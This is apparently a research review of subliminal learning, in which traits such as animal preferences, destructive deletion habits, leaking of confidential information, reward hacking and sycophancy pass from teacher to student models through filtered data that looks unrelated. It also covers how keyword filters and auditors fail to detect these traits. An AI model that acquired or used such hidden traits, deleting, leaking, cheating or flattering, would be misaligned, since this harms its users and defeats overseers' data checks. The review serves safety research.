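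Studies disagree about whether the order of the numbers matters. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled numbers across the teacher's replies, transfer in GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply, and Schrodi and colleagues saw the same in Qwen and Gemma. This suggests that the signal depends on where a number appears. But Tang and colleagues found that the frequencies alone could be enough. They replaced every number in a set of lists with one drawn at random, based only on how often the teacher began its replies with each number. These artificial lists retained 40 to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models and 5 to 36% in larger OLMo models. Unlike the models in the shuffling experiments, the Pythia and OLMo models had not been trained as chat assistants, so both sets of results may be right.

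The signal is very weak in any single list, whatever form it takes. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's lists from a control's. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet the student acquired the preference. A difference too small to identify in one list can add up over 10,000 lists. This may be why neither people nor language models could find the trait by inspecting examples.

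### How reliably the effect replicates

The basic result holds up, but the strength of the effect varies greatly between models. Van der Weijden and colleagues tested three open-weight models and found a strong effect in Qwen2.5, a weaker one in Gemma 3 and almost none in Ministral. They also replaced animals with actors and politicians, and numbers with chess moves. Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals, and chess moves generally passed preferences on less strongly than numbers did. In the strongest case, a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student.

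Qwen students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. The form of the question may partly explain this. Only about half of the answers from Qwen's animal students named any animal, compared with about 99% for the control. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes students that reply "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mention their teacher's animal in answers to everyday requests such as "Tell me a short story". A test that counts only exact one-word answers would miss the trait in these students, even though it is one a model can state.

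The effect was inconsistent in other experiments. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models. Schrodi and colleagues found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested more natural data, in which the teacher faithfully paraphrased texts unrelated to its favourite animal. Students of a teacher that preferred dolphins named dolphins 53.1% of the time, compared with 34.0% for students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 percentage points for eagles and under 3 for elephants and wolves. It was 3.6 points for owls, too small to rule out chance, and earlier attempts with dogs and flies had failed.

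Nief and colleagues found that most of the variation in their results came from which set of numbers the teacher produced, and less came from repeating the training on the same set. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained five students for each preference, but all five used the same 10,000 examples, so their error bars leave out what may be the largest source of variation. The same concern applies to any study of actions that relies on one dataset from one teacher.

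The measured preference also depends on the system prompt. When Nief and colleagues tested cat students with a different system prompt from the one used in training, the students named cats under 4% of the time, down from as much as 39%. An evaluator who tested them only under the new prompt would have missed the preference.

### Teachers and students with different base models

The theorem shows that a shared starting point is enough to keep the student's first step from leading away from the teacher, but it does not rule out transfer between models with different starting points. Tang and colleagues looked for such transfer by training many small models that shared some features and differed in others. They counted the students that gave the target animal's name a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how much the probability had risen.

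| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

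Some preference passed in every condition, so a shared starting point is not necessary, but the effect was usually much weaker without one. The last column shows only the students that beat every control. Tang and colleagues note that the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

With logit distillation, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs that used the same model. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, probably because the training signal included the teacher's probabilities for animal names. In one pair of Pythia models of different sizes, removing those names from the signal left almost no transfer. Some of this transfer therefore seems to depend on information that any model could use.

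The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little of it from any of them. Therefore, even if the preference doesn't pass between one pair of models, either model may still be unsafe in other combinations.

Ordinary text can carry preferences between models more strongly than numbers do. The post *subliminal learning across models* describes a Gemma 3 teacher that answered everyday requests while favouring Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. Filters removed answers that referred to the favoured subject, and a language model that had been told what to look for screened the rest. Students from the Qwen and OLMo families still started naming the subject as a favourite, but control students did not.

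The post acknowledges that this is not strictly subliminal, because the text retained some associations with the subject. The data favouring New York, for instance, included recommendations of public transport as a response to climate change, and the data favouring Stalin often contained the phrase "forging ahead". In a test described in the comments, Claude Opus 4.5 identified three of the five subjects from samples when told how the data had been made, and one of those three when told only that the data might be poisoned.

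Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models through numbers. They consider subtle traces of meaning a plausible explanation for the stronger results with text. This matters for oversight because a capable monitor built on a different model might learn to recognise a signal whose meaning many models share, but may be unable to recognise one that depends on a single model's weights.

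A teacher may not have to write the data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* proposes a general mechanism by which datasets can influence a model in ways that no single example reveals. As Feng and colleagues describe that work, the student trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers selected from an existing dataset.

### A preference or only a concept

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* showed, using cat-loving and cat-hating teachers, that a student can acquire a concept without its teacher's attitude. The results were less consistent when students were asked which animal they hated instead of which they loved. Of the three students whose teacher hated cats, two almost never named a cat and the third did so in 60% of its answers, so the average of 20% is not typical of any of them. With so few students, it is hard to say how often a student acquires the attitude along with the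 concept.

For owls, as for the colour crimson, the attitude seemed to pass from teacher to student. Students of the owl-lover named owls as a favourite in 9% of sampled answers, and students of the owl-hater in 0%. But the owl-hater's students gave the word "owl" a higher probability than the original model did, so their interest in owls had increased. A study that measured only probabilities would have recorded this as transfer of a preference.

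The experiment also used the students to guide an image generator. When the prompt asked for a loved animal, students of cat-loving teachers increased the share of cat pictures by 16.5 percentage points, and students of cat-hating teachers increased it by 7.8. When the prompt asked for a hated animal, the increases were 25.2 and 15.1 points respectively. Both groups produced more cats with either prompt, so the pictures reflected the subject of cats far more than the teachers' attitude to them.

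This ambiguity makes the owl result weaker evidence that actions can pass from teacher to student than it first appears. A student can pass the standard test just by becoming more likely to mention owls, but it acquires a habit of deleting files only if it actually deletes them more often.

### When a similar trait appears instead

A student can also acquire a trait close to its teacher's. The students in the ordinary-text experiment often named Lenin when their teacher favoured Stalin, or Eastern Orthodoxy when it favoured Catholicism. The researchers did not count these answers as successes, so their figures understate how much the students had changed.

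*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* measured how common this is. For each teacher, it calculated how much training had increased the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers:

gain = average over questions of log(probability after training ÷ probability before training)

The study covered colours, animals and cities, and used several models and kinds of data. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 508 of the 900, at least one of the answers that gained more came from the same group as the teacher's trait, such as a similar colour or a city in the same region. For example, a student whose teacher loved emerald could show a larger gain for green than for emerald.

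This measure favours rare answers. An answer whose probability rises from 0.1% to 0.4% gains log 4, while one that rises from 20% to 40% gains only log 2, even though the second change affects far more replies. So the researchers also ranked the answers by their final probability, and the pattern persisted.

Early in training, students shifted towards a broad group of similar traits, and the differences between traits became clearer later.

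## An action preference: agents that delete things

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, and it shows its preferences through the tools it picks. Dang and colleagues tested whether such a preference passes from teacher to student, using a teacher that favours deletion. They published the study in April 2026 and later revised it, raising the number of test tasks from 20 to 100 and adding a closer control and a longer test.

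### From the teacher's habit to the student's test

The teacher trained on 150 tasks, such as "Purge expired database records", each paired with a plan that used destructive tools. It then wrote 400 trajectories, or plans of action, for tasks that gave no reason to delete anything, such as listing a directory or searching for a user. In the first version of the study, the keyword filter removed about 15% of these plans, and the student trained on the rest.

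The test tasks were ambiguous, and none included an instruction to delete anything. In one, the agent was asked to handle an account that had violated the terms of service, and in another, to deal with a suspicious file. It could delete the file or terminate the account, but it could also archive the file, suspend the account, make a backup or flag the case for review.

Dang and colleagues call the quantity they measured deletion propensity. For a model with weights θ, it is

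P_del(θ) = average over ambiguous tasks t of Σ π_θ(a | t)

where the sum runs over the destructive actions a, and π_θ(a | t) is the probability that the model chooses action a in task t. Suppose a model faces two tasks. In one, it deletes the file with probability 0.2 and purges the data with probability 0.1. In the other, it terminates the account with probability 0.1. Its deletion propensity is (0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.2. In practice, the experimenters recorded whether the model's first substantive action was destructive and averaged the results.

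An average can hide large differences between tasks. A model that always deletes suspicious files but never deletes accounts could have the same average as one that deletes occasionally in every task. The first would be easier to catch, because any test that included a suspicious file would reveal the habit.

### A large average from three very different runs

The student's 35.5% rate of destructive first actions is the average of three runs, which gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Each run used a different random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in an experiment.

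All three are well above the base model's 1.2%, so the students did change, but how much a typical student changes is much less certain. A conventional 95% confidence interval calculated from the three runs extends from below zero to about 99%. Narrowing it would require more training runs. Testing each student on more tasks would not help much, because the uncertainty comes from differences between students.

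The spread could also mislead a developer who checks only one student before release. If that student were the 8.8% run, the developer might think the habit had barely passed from the teacher, even though another student trained by the same recipe could be far more destructive.

### Separating the trait from the effect of training

A student's rise over its base model has two parts. The distillation effect is the change that would follow from training on plans of this kind even if the teacher had no taste for deletion. The trait effect is whatever the teacher's habit adds. With a control student, the two can be separated:

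student − base = (control − base) + (student − control)

The first bracket is the distillation effect and the second is the trait effect. Their sizes depend on which control is used as the middle term. The deleting teacher's student exceeded the base model by 34.3 percentage points. With the random-task control (16.4%), distillation accounts for 15.2 of those points, or 44%. With the format-matched control (6.9%), whose teacher learned to use reversible tools instead of destructive ones, it accounts for 5.7 points, or 17%.

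The format-matched control is closer in most respects, but its teacher also learned to choose reversible tools where deletion was possible. If habits of action pass from teacher to student, this student may have acquired the same preference, and its 6.9% would then be lower than the score of a student with a neutral teacher. The trait effect of 28.6 points would therefore be too large. The random-task control gives 19.1 points, but its teacher's plans differed in more ways, so neither figure is clearly right. A better comparison would be a teacher trained in the same format on tasks where neither deletion nor its reversible substitutes apply.

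The weakest of the three runs scored 8.8%, below the random-task control and only just above the format-matched control. The trait effect is therefore clear in only two of the three students.

### When agents can look before they act

The single-turn test scores only the first substantive action, so it counts some hasty choices as destructive. Dang and colleagues therefore ran a multi-turn test, in which agents could investigate first, and counted the episodes that ended in destruction. The deleting teacher's student ended 33.9% of its episodes this way, compared with 6.4% at baseline.

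The gap between this student and the format-matched control was still about 20 points. This is the study's strongest evidence that the habit itself passed to the student. Haste alone can't explain the gap, because the format-matched student should also have learned to skip the investigation from its own teacher's terse plans. The possible preference for reversible tools could still account for some of the 20 points.

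The base model's rate is higher than in the single-turn test, perhaps because a longer episode gives an agent more opportunities to do something destructive. The student's rate hardly changed, so its rise over the base model shrank from 34.3 to 27.5 points. Comparing only the students' scores across the two tests would miss this drop.

### Other evidence that harmless agent data change behaviour

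The distillation effect also appears outside this experiment. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary demonstrations of web browsing and coding, with no harmful teacher. Llama-3.1-8B then completed 61.9% of the harmful tasks in a web-browsing test, up from 23.8%, and refused 7.9%, down from 31.8%.

Some of this rise probably reflects skill. The same training raised Llama's success on harmless web tasks from 2.4% to 22.4%, and an agent that can use websites will complete more requests of every kind. The effect is clearer in Qwen2.5-7B, which after training refused harmful requests more often (12.7%, up from 3.2%) but also completed many more of them (57.1%, up from 14.3%). The harmful requests in these tests were also explicit, whereas the deletion student chose the harmful action without being asked. Even so, a rise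 in harmful actions after training on agent data does not prove that a teacher passed anything on.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) separates the two effects more finely by comparing several datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote trajectories in which an agent overcomes obstacles by hostile means, such as terminating another program's process. Gemini then filtered out the hostile steps. Other trajectories were harmless from the start. Dixit trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset of about 1,000 examples and ran each copy 1,000 times in a scenario where an agent can leak confidential information.

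| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |
| Trajectories written as harmless | 15.5% |
| Hostile trajectories with the hostile steps removed | 24.6% |
| Hostile trajectories, unfiltered | 24.9% |

The hostile steps made almost no difference. Training on tool use alone added 2.7 points, and training on Gemini's harmless trajectories added another 8.2. The remaining 9.1 points are the difference between training on trajectories that were originally hostile and training on ones that never were, although neither dataset contained any hostile steps by the time the model trained on it.

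Dixit concludes that the hostile disposition is spread through the whole trajectory. A more mundane possibility is that the student used cues in the system messages, which the filter was instructed to leave unchanged. Each message listed every tool written for the hostile version of the task, including tools for monitoring resources. Dixit found no suspicious tool names, but the lists could still have indicated what sort of situation the student was in. The teacher and student also came from different companies, so this experiment provides little evidence about signals that depend on a shared base model. All the leaking rates come from one prompt.

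The leaking rate was 15.5% when Gemini wrote the harmless trajectories and 11.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them from the same instructions. The size of the distillation effect therefore depends on which model wrote the data, so a control student is informative only if its teacher is as similar as possible to the suspected teacher.

### A preference between shell commands

Deletion is an extreme case, and an agent that picks from a short list of tools has few ways to act. Dang and colleagues also tested a harmless preference with agents that write their own shell commands. Their teacher tried chmod before alternatives such as chown, which changes a file's owner. The researchers counted only the first permission-related command, because an unbiased agent may also need chmod at some point.

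The student's rate rose from 5% to 30%, while the control student's stayed at 5%. This comparison is cleaner than the one for deletion because training on short plans did not by itself favour chmod, whereas it had favoured deletion. But with only 20 tasks, the rise was from one task to six. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives about a 9% chance of a gap at least this large if the two models had the same preference.

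They also tried TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, but the result is too weak to support a conclusion.

### Larger teachers, and a student from another family

The first version of the study compared teachers and students of different sizes. The Llama models have 3 or 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen model has 7 billion. Each entry gives the base model's rate, then the student's.

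| Teacher | Student | Destructive action first | chmod first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 5% → 100% | 5% → 30% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 5% → 100% | 10% → 55% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 0% → 35% | 10% → 15% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 0% → 10% | 5% → 5% |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 20% → 100% | 0% → 45% |
| Llama 8B, random tasks (control) | Llama 8B | 5% → 25% | 5% → 5% |

The abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still leads with the 100% figure, which Dang and colleagues obtained with only 20 ambiguous tasks. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 5%, as a single pass over 20 tasks would produce. Dang and colleagues describe their results as averages over three seeds, but such averages would normally include values between those multiples. Results differed widely between seeds in the revised study, so the individual entries deserve little weight.

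The 8B teacher affected every student strongly, while the 3B teacher had less effect, even on a student that shared its starting weights. Dang and colleagues infer that more capable teachers transmit habits more effectively. Two teachers are too few to establish this, and they differ in more than size. In the chmod experiment, for example, the 3B teachers had learned the habit less thoroughly, choosing chmod first 80% or 85% of the time.

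The pattern also differs from the owl experiments, where a preference usually passed only between models with the same base. Here, the 3B student changed far more when its teacher was the 8B model than when teacher and student started from the same weights. The theorem about shared starting points cannot explain this, because models of different sizes don't have corresponding weights. Either the plans contained a signal that any capable model could use, or much of the rise was a distillation effect.

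This question matters most for the Qwen student. Dang and colleagues take its rise from 20% to 100% as evidence that the signal does not depend on model family. But their only control students were Llama models, and Qwen may react differently to terse plans. They also did not put the Qwen student through the multi-turn test. Qwen was already the most destructive of the base models, and Hahm and colleagues found that harmful completions by the same Qwen model quadrupled after training on harmless agent data.

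Training a Qwen student on plans from the format-matched Llama teacher would show how much of the rise comes from the plans' format. Until someone does this, the result could mean either that a habit passes between model families or that the Qwen model just learned to act hastily.

### Where in the plans the signal could be

If the habit did pass, something in the filtered plans must have carried it. Dang and colleagues did not identify it in the first version of their study. The signal could be the plans' style, the teacher's choice of actions, or the filter's selection of plans. These possibilities have different consequences for cleaning the data.

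Style includes the length of a plan, its wording and how quickly the model commits to an action. The format-matched control already limits this explanation, because its teacher learned to write similar plans and its student was much less destructive. A subtler difference in wording might remain, which could be tested by having a neutral model rewrite every plan while keeping the actions the same. If the student still became destructive, wording could not be the main source. Dixit cites an experiment of this kind by Draganov and colleagues, in which the student still picked up the teacher's attitude after the entire dataset was paraphrased. That trait was a sentiment expressed in text, so the result may not carry over to tool use.

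The choice of actions could matter even when every available action is harmless. Suppose a deleting teacher, asked to deal with a cluttered folder, tends to move files at once, while an ordinary model first lists them and reports back. A student that imitates the teacher would learn to take the most drastic action available, which is moving a file in the safe tasks but deleting one in an ambiguous task. This transfer would be just as unwelcome, but it would not be subliminal in the strict sense, because the student would be generalising in the ordinary way from a visible pattern. An overseer could in principle find that pattern by counting how often each tool appears.

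Dixit suggests an experiment that could show whether the signal lies in the names of the tools or in the order in which they are used. The experimenters would replace the names with randomly chosen synonyms and train a new student. If the effect disappeared, that would show the names had mattered, but if it survived, the signal would more probably lie in the sequence of steps.

### How a filter can add a signal

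The choice of what to keep in a dataset is itself information, even though filters are meant to take information out. In a hypothetical example using the numbers from the deletion experiment, 200 of the teacher's 400 plans act at once and 200 investigate first. The plans that investigate are longer, so they are more likely to contain one of the filtered words by accident, as in "check for removed users". The filter discards 50 of them and only 10 of the plans that act at once. This removes 15% of the data and leaves 190 plans that act at once and 150 that investigate first.

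Suppose each hasty plan pushes the student one small step towards acting at once, and each careful plan pushes it one step back. Before filtering, the pushes cancel. Afterwards, they add up to 40 steps towards haste. Filtering changes the proportion of hasty to careful plans without changing any of the plans themselves. The signal is only in that proportion, so someone who read all 340 plans one at a time could approve every one of them.

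*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* shows that selection can have such an effect in real models. Most examples in a dataset have nothing to do with a given trait, but each still correlates with it slightly, either positively or negatively. When a subset contains many examples with a slight positive correlation, their influence adds up. In one demonstration, a model trained on a subset of an ordinary dataset began to answer in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. The effect persisted across models with different architectures.

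*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that students trained on a selected subset of answers showed more of the intended trait than control students trained on a random subset. Both subsets came from the same pool, so the difference must come from the selection.

Both studies show that selecting examples is sometimes enough to produce the trait, but the experimenters chose the examples for that purpose. A keyword filter isn't designed to produce the trait, so its accidental effect could be much weaker, or could push the student away from deletion.

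A commenter made a similar conjecture about a related experiment, described in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. The experimenters encouraged a model to cheat on coding problems by writing code for the special cases in the tests, kept only its honest solutions, and trained models on them without the encouragement. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards. The commenter guessed that the filter had discarded the problems that lend themselves to cheating and kept those on which even a model inclined to cheat would not.

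The experimenters replied that they had sampled ten solutions to each problem, so many of the tempting problems still contributed an honest solution. This makes problem selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The solutions also carried visible traces, since half of the written reasoning mentioned a test case. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after the same training.

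In the deletion experiment, the filter also makes it harder to compare the student with its control. A deleting teacher uses the filtered words more often than a harmless one does, so the filter removes different kinds of plan from the two datasets. The student and its control then differ in what the filter removed from their data as well as in their teachers. Experimenters could isolate part of this effect by having the base model write plans only for the tasks where the deleting teacher's plans survived the filter. If a student trained on these plans became more destructive than one trained on the base model's plans for randomly chosen tasks, the selection of tasks would be partly responsible.

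### An auditor with almost nothing to remove

Dang and colleagues tested whether an auditor that reads more flexibly than a keyword list would catch what the list misses. The auditor removed one of the 1,200 trajectories it examined, and transfer did not fall.

Removing one trajectory in 1,200 barely changes the training data, so there was no reason to expect less transfer. The test does show that the auditor found almost nothing to object to. This agrees with the owl experiment, where language models could not reliably detect the trait in the numbers.

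The test is weaker evidence on whether detection is possible at all. An auditor that judges each trajectory separately would miss a difference in proportions, like the surplus of hasty plans in the example above. To find it, the auditor would have to compare the whole dataset with one from a harmless teacher.

### A habit that depended on a trigger

Testing a teacher easily reveals a habit of deleting at every opportunity, but a habit that appears only under a particular condition would be harder to find. Dang and colleagues therefore trained a teacher to delete only when a trigger was present, then trained students on its plans for safe tasks, and found that the students did not inherit the deletion habit.

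One possible reason is that the student's first training step depends on J · Δ_T, the difference that the teacher's training made to its outputs on the transfer prompts. A teacher that always favours deletion may handle even harmless tasks a little differently from the base model. A conditional teacher has learned to behave normally without the trigger, so its outputs on harmless prompts may be almost the same as the base model's. If so, J · Δ_T is close to zero and the student has almost nothing to learn from.

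A student of a conditional teacher also has more to learn, because it must pick up both the destructive action and the circumstances that call for it. It has to do so from the same few hundred plans that gave uneven results for the simpler habit, so the failure is weak evidence that conditional habits cannot pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues did transfer a trigger using far more data, 90,000 number sequences together with the teacher's probabilities. Their student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and 0.0% of those with a male name.

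## A conditional habit: agreeing with false claims

The teacher that deleted things only after a trigger did not pass on its habit, perhaps because nothing in the transfer data triggered it. Sycophancy is also conditional, since a model can endorse a false claim only when someone makes one. Madl tested whether sycophancy passes to a student when the transfer data contain claims but the training ignores the words of agreement. For comparison, Madl used a similar pipeline to test a much simpler trait, a preference for a single word. Both traits passed, but a change to the training that stopped the word preference from passing had almost no effect on sycophancy.

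### A favoured word left out of the training

Madl trained two small teacher models, Pythia-410M and Qwen3.5-0.8B, to assign a higher probability to one token, such as "seven" or "owl", on neutral prompts. Training stopped once this probability reached about 0.20, so that the teacher could still write fluently. The student started as a copy of the base model and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities after strings of random tokens.

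In ordinary logit distillation, the student would learn the favoured word directly from its raised probability. To prevent this, Madl masked the word in both models, so that the training loss compared only the probabilities of the other tokens. Even so, the student's probability for the word rose from about 0.00007 to an average of 0.51 in Pythia and 0.62 in Qwen. These values are well above the teacher's target of 0.20, although some teachers overshot that target. The student's probability can exceed the teacher's because the masked loss has no term to hold it down.

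This trait is verbal and easy to notice afterwards. When Madl used brand names as the favoured words, students named the brand in free text on all 28 neutral prompts, whereas the base model never did.

### How related words share directions

A language model processes its input through many layers, which Madl calls the body. The body produces a hidden state h, a list of numbers from which the model works out the next token. The output matrix W, also called the output head, turns h into scores. It has one row for each token, and the score of token i is the dot product

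logit(i) = Wᵢ · h

Pythia-410M has about 50,000 tokens, but each token's row has only 1,024 numbers. At most 1,024 rows can be perpendicular to one another, so many must overlap. The rows for words that fit the same contexts tend to overlap most, because the model has to raise and lower those words' scores together.

Suppose a model has two numbers per row, and the row for "eight" is (2, 0), the row for "seven" is (2, 1) and the row for "table" is (0, 2). The teacher favours "seven", which makes "eight" more likely as well. The student's training ignores "seven", but the student still has to match the higher score for "eight", so it shifts its hidden state by (1, 0). This raises the scores of both "eight" and "seven" by 2 and leaves the score of "table" unchanged, so "seven" becomes about seven times as likely relative to "table".

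The real students changed in much the same way. When Madl masked "seven", the tokens that gained most were "eight", "nine" and "six". When Madl masked "owl", the tokens that gained most included "eagle" and versions of "owl" with different capitalisation. A single shift in the hidden state accounted for 99.5% of the variation in how much each token's score rose. This fits the finding by Blank, Bhatia and colleagues that students of prompted teachers learn something like a steering vector.

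### Removing the overlap

If the preference transfers through the overlap, removing the overlap should stop the transfer. Madl edited the student's row for the favoured word by subtracting the parts that pointed along the rows of its closest neighbours. In the example above, this would change "seven" from (2, 1) to (0, 1), and the shift of (1, 0) would no longer affect the score for "seven".

In Pythia, the edit cut the student's probability for the word from about 0.5 to below 0.001. The same kind of edit along random directions changed nothing. The edited model predicted ordinary text as well as before, and it could still learn the word when the training included it, reaching a probability of 0.93. Madl repeated the test with one word in a Pythia model 17 times larger, where the probability fell from 0.54 to almost zero.

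The edit also shortens the row, from a length of about 2.2 to 1 in the example. A shorter row makes it harder for the token to reach a high score for any reason, so the shortening itself could explain the result. The random edit doesn't rule this out, because random directions remove much less of the row. Madl therefore ran two further tests that didn't change the row.

In the first test, Madl masked the tokens closest to the favoured word as well as the word itself. Masking the 5, 20 and then 100 closest tokens lowered the student's probability for the word from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03. Masking equally common but unrelated tokens left it at 0.49. In the second test, Madl took the base model's own probabilities, raised only those of the related words, and trained a student on the result, without using a teacher that had a preference. The student's probability for the favoured word rose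 to as much as 0.13, compared with at most 0.0002 when Madl raised the probabilities of unrelated words instead.

The overlap therefore carries the word from teacher to student, since removing it stops the transfer while open teaching still works. A filter that deleted only the word "owl" would not remove the overlap.

### Why the word passes between base models

The owl preference in the number experiments usually passed only between models with the same base, but the favoured word also passed between models with different bases. It passed slightly more strongly from a Pythia teacher to a separately trained Pythia model than to a student with the teacher's own base. RedPajama-3B differs from Pythia in size, training data and starting weights but splits text into the same tokens. As a student, it gave the favoured word an average probability of 0.58 over twelve words.

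This is possible because separately trained models learn similar overlaps. Madl listed each word's 40 closest neighbours in the two Pythia models and found that the two lists had about 32 in common. Coverage, a check that compares the student's first update with the teacher's change in weights, therefore cannot explain whether the word will pass to the student. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Learning Through Noise* that transfer in a small image network depended on compatible output heads and did not need closely matched starting weights.

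Overlapping rows do not fully explain the owl experiment. Schrodi and colleagues concluded that transfer through number sequences does not depend on such overlaps. When Madl used number sequences to pass on a favourite digit, the student's probability for that digit rose about 110-fold, but only to 0.017. Removing the overlap eliminated the effect, which was far smaller than with random tokens. Madl does not claim that overlap is the main carrier in the number experiments.

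### Measuring agreement with false claims

Testing whether a student has become sycophantic requires more than counting how often it agrees. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), in which users take opposite sides of the same question, reports that a model agreed with one side of a cats-versus-dogs question in 100% of trials and with the other in 95%. On the shape of the Earth, it agreed with one side in 0% of trials and with the other in 100%. A test of only the second side would give almost the same result for both questions, even though the model was agreeing indiscriminately about cats and dogs and answering accurately about the Earth.

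A student may also just become more inclined to say "yes". *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) warns that yes/no tests mix sycophancy with shifts in a model's general bias towards one answer. One correlation between kinds of test was 0.65 when the paper averaged two wordings of the question, but 0.34 with only the wording in which giving in meant answering "yes".

Madl's measure subtracts this general bias:

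transfer = change in agreement with false claims − change in agreement with true claims

Both changes are relative to the base model. Madl measured agreement as the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of an agreeing reply to that of a correcting one. If training adds the same amount b to this agreement score for every claim, both changes equal b and the transfer is zero.

The logarithmic measure avoids counting a general shift towards "yes" as sycophancy. Suppose the base model agrees with 5% of false claims and 95% of true ones. A uniform shift towards "yes" that raises the first figure to 50% raises the second only to 99.7%, because it is already close to 100%. Subtracting percentages would give about 40 points of apparent sycophancy, while the logarithmic measure gives zero.

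Rearranging the terms shows what the measure captures:

transfer = (base, true − base, false) − (student, true − student, false)

The first bracket is how much more readily the base model agrees with true claims than with false ones, and the second is the same difference for the student. The measure is therefore how much less a claim's truth affects the student's agreement than the base model's. A student that had forgotten the facts could also score highly, so a high score alone doesn't prove sycophancy. Madl used only facts the model knew before training, and checked separately whether the student affirmed the user's specific false answer.

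Models also seem to distinguish the two kinds of agreement internally. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) gave models simple claims such as "18 − 12 = 5" and compared the activation directions for agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones. The two directions were nearly identical in the early layers (cosine 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (cosine 0.07). Steering a model along one direction changed that kind of agreement and had little effect on the other. A student could therefore become sycophantic without becoming more agreeable in general.

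### The habit passes when agreement words are masked

Madl trained the sycophantic teacher, a version of Gemma-3-1B, to agree with users' claims and to answer neutrally when there was no claim. On false claims, its agreement score rose from −5.2 to +15.2. Before training, correction was about 180 times as probable as agreement; afterwards, agreement was about four million times as probable as correction. The teacher had learned a conditional habit, since the probability of agreement words stayed at 0.002 when a prompt contained no claim.

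The student trained on the teacher's probabilities for new prompts that contained claims. Madl masked "yes", "no", "right", "wrong" and similar words, so the training did not directly teach the student to use them. The student still acquired 0.63 of the teacher's effect (range 0.60 to 0.67 across three runs). On prompts without a claim, its probability for agreement words was only 0.06.

Without masking, the student acquired more of the effect (0.77), but its probability for agreement words on prompts without a claim rose to 0.96. It had learned to say "yes" to almost any prompt. Masking therefore made the transferred habit weaker but more specific to prompts with a claim.

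Madl then masked the words related to the agreement words, as in the experiment with the favoured word. The table compares the two traits, showing the student's probabilities for the favoured word and, for sycophancy, shares of the teacher's effect.

| Training | Favoured word | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Trait words masked | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Related words masked too | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Only the body trained | 0.54 | 0.66 |
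| Only the output matrix trained | near 0 | 0.08 |

Masking related words almost eliminated the preference for the word but barely changed the habit. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so the comparison is not exact. A list of related words could also miss subtler signs of agreement, so Madl masked the tokens that best predicted the teacher's stance, along with their neighbours, up to 1,000 tokens in total, and the habit still passed to the student.

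When Madl stored the student's weights with fewer digits of precision during training, the probability of the favoured word in Pythia fell from 0.51 to 0.04, but sycophancy hardly changed.

### Swapping the body and the output head

The last row of the table suggests that the habit depends on the body, but the output matrix may have learned too slowly. With more training, the matrix acquired 0.21 of the teacher's effect. Madl avoided this problem by transplanting parts of finished models, which required no further training.

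In both Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, a student's body with the base model's output head kept the habit in full, while the base model's body with the student's head showed almost none of it. To check that the test could detect a trait in the head, Madl wrote a word preference directly into the head of a Pythia model. With that head on the base model's body, the word had a probability of 1.00, and the preference vanished when Madl replaced the head.

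The transplants do not distinguish the favoured word from the habit, however, because training changed the body in both cases. When a student had acquired the word through masked training, its body with the base model's head still gave the word a probability of 0.48. The word depends on overlapping rows in the output matrix to turn the change in the body into a higher score, while the habit does not depend on overlap with the agreement words.

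Little is known about what carries the habit within the body. Madl removed the part of the student's weight change that pointed in the same direction as the teacher's, and 80 to 88% of the transferred effect remained. Shrinking the weight change by the same amount without favouring any direction had almost no effect. The teacher's direction therefore matters, but most of the habit passes some other way, which makes it harder to remove than the word. Madl also found that scans of the finished student could detect a change but could not identify a single word to edit.

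### A second model family and a contrarian teacher

Madl repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B and with a contrarian teacher, which disagreed with users whether or not they were right. With the trait words masked, students acquired 0.49 to 0.69 of the teacher's effect across both model families and both habits. Training only the body transferred 0.55 to 0.73 of the effect, compared with 0.04 to 0.21 for training only the output matrix.

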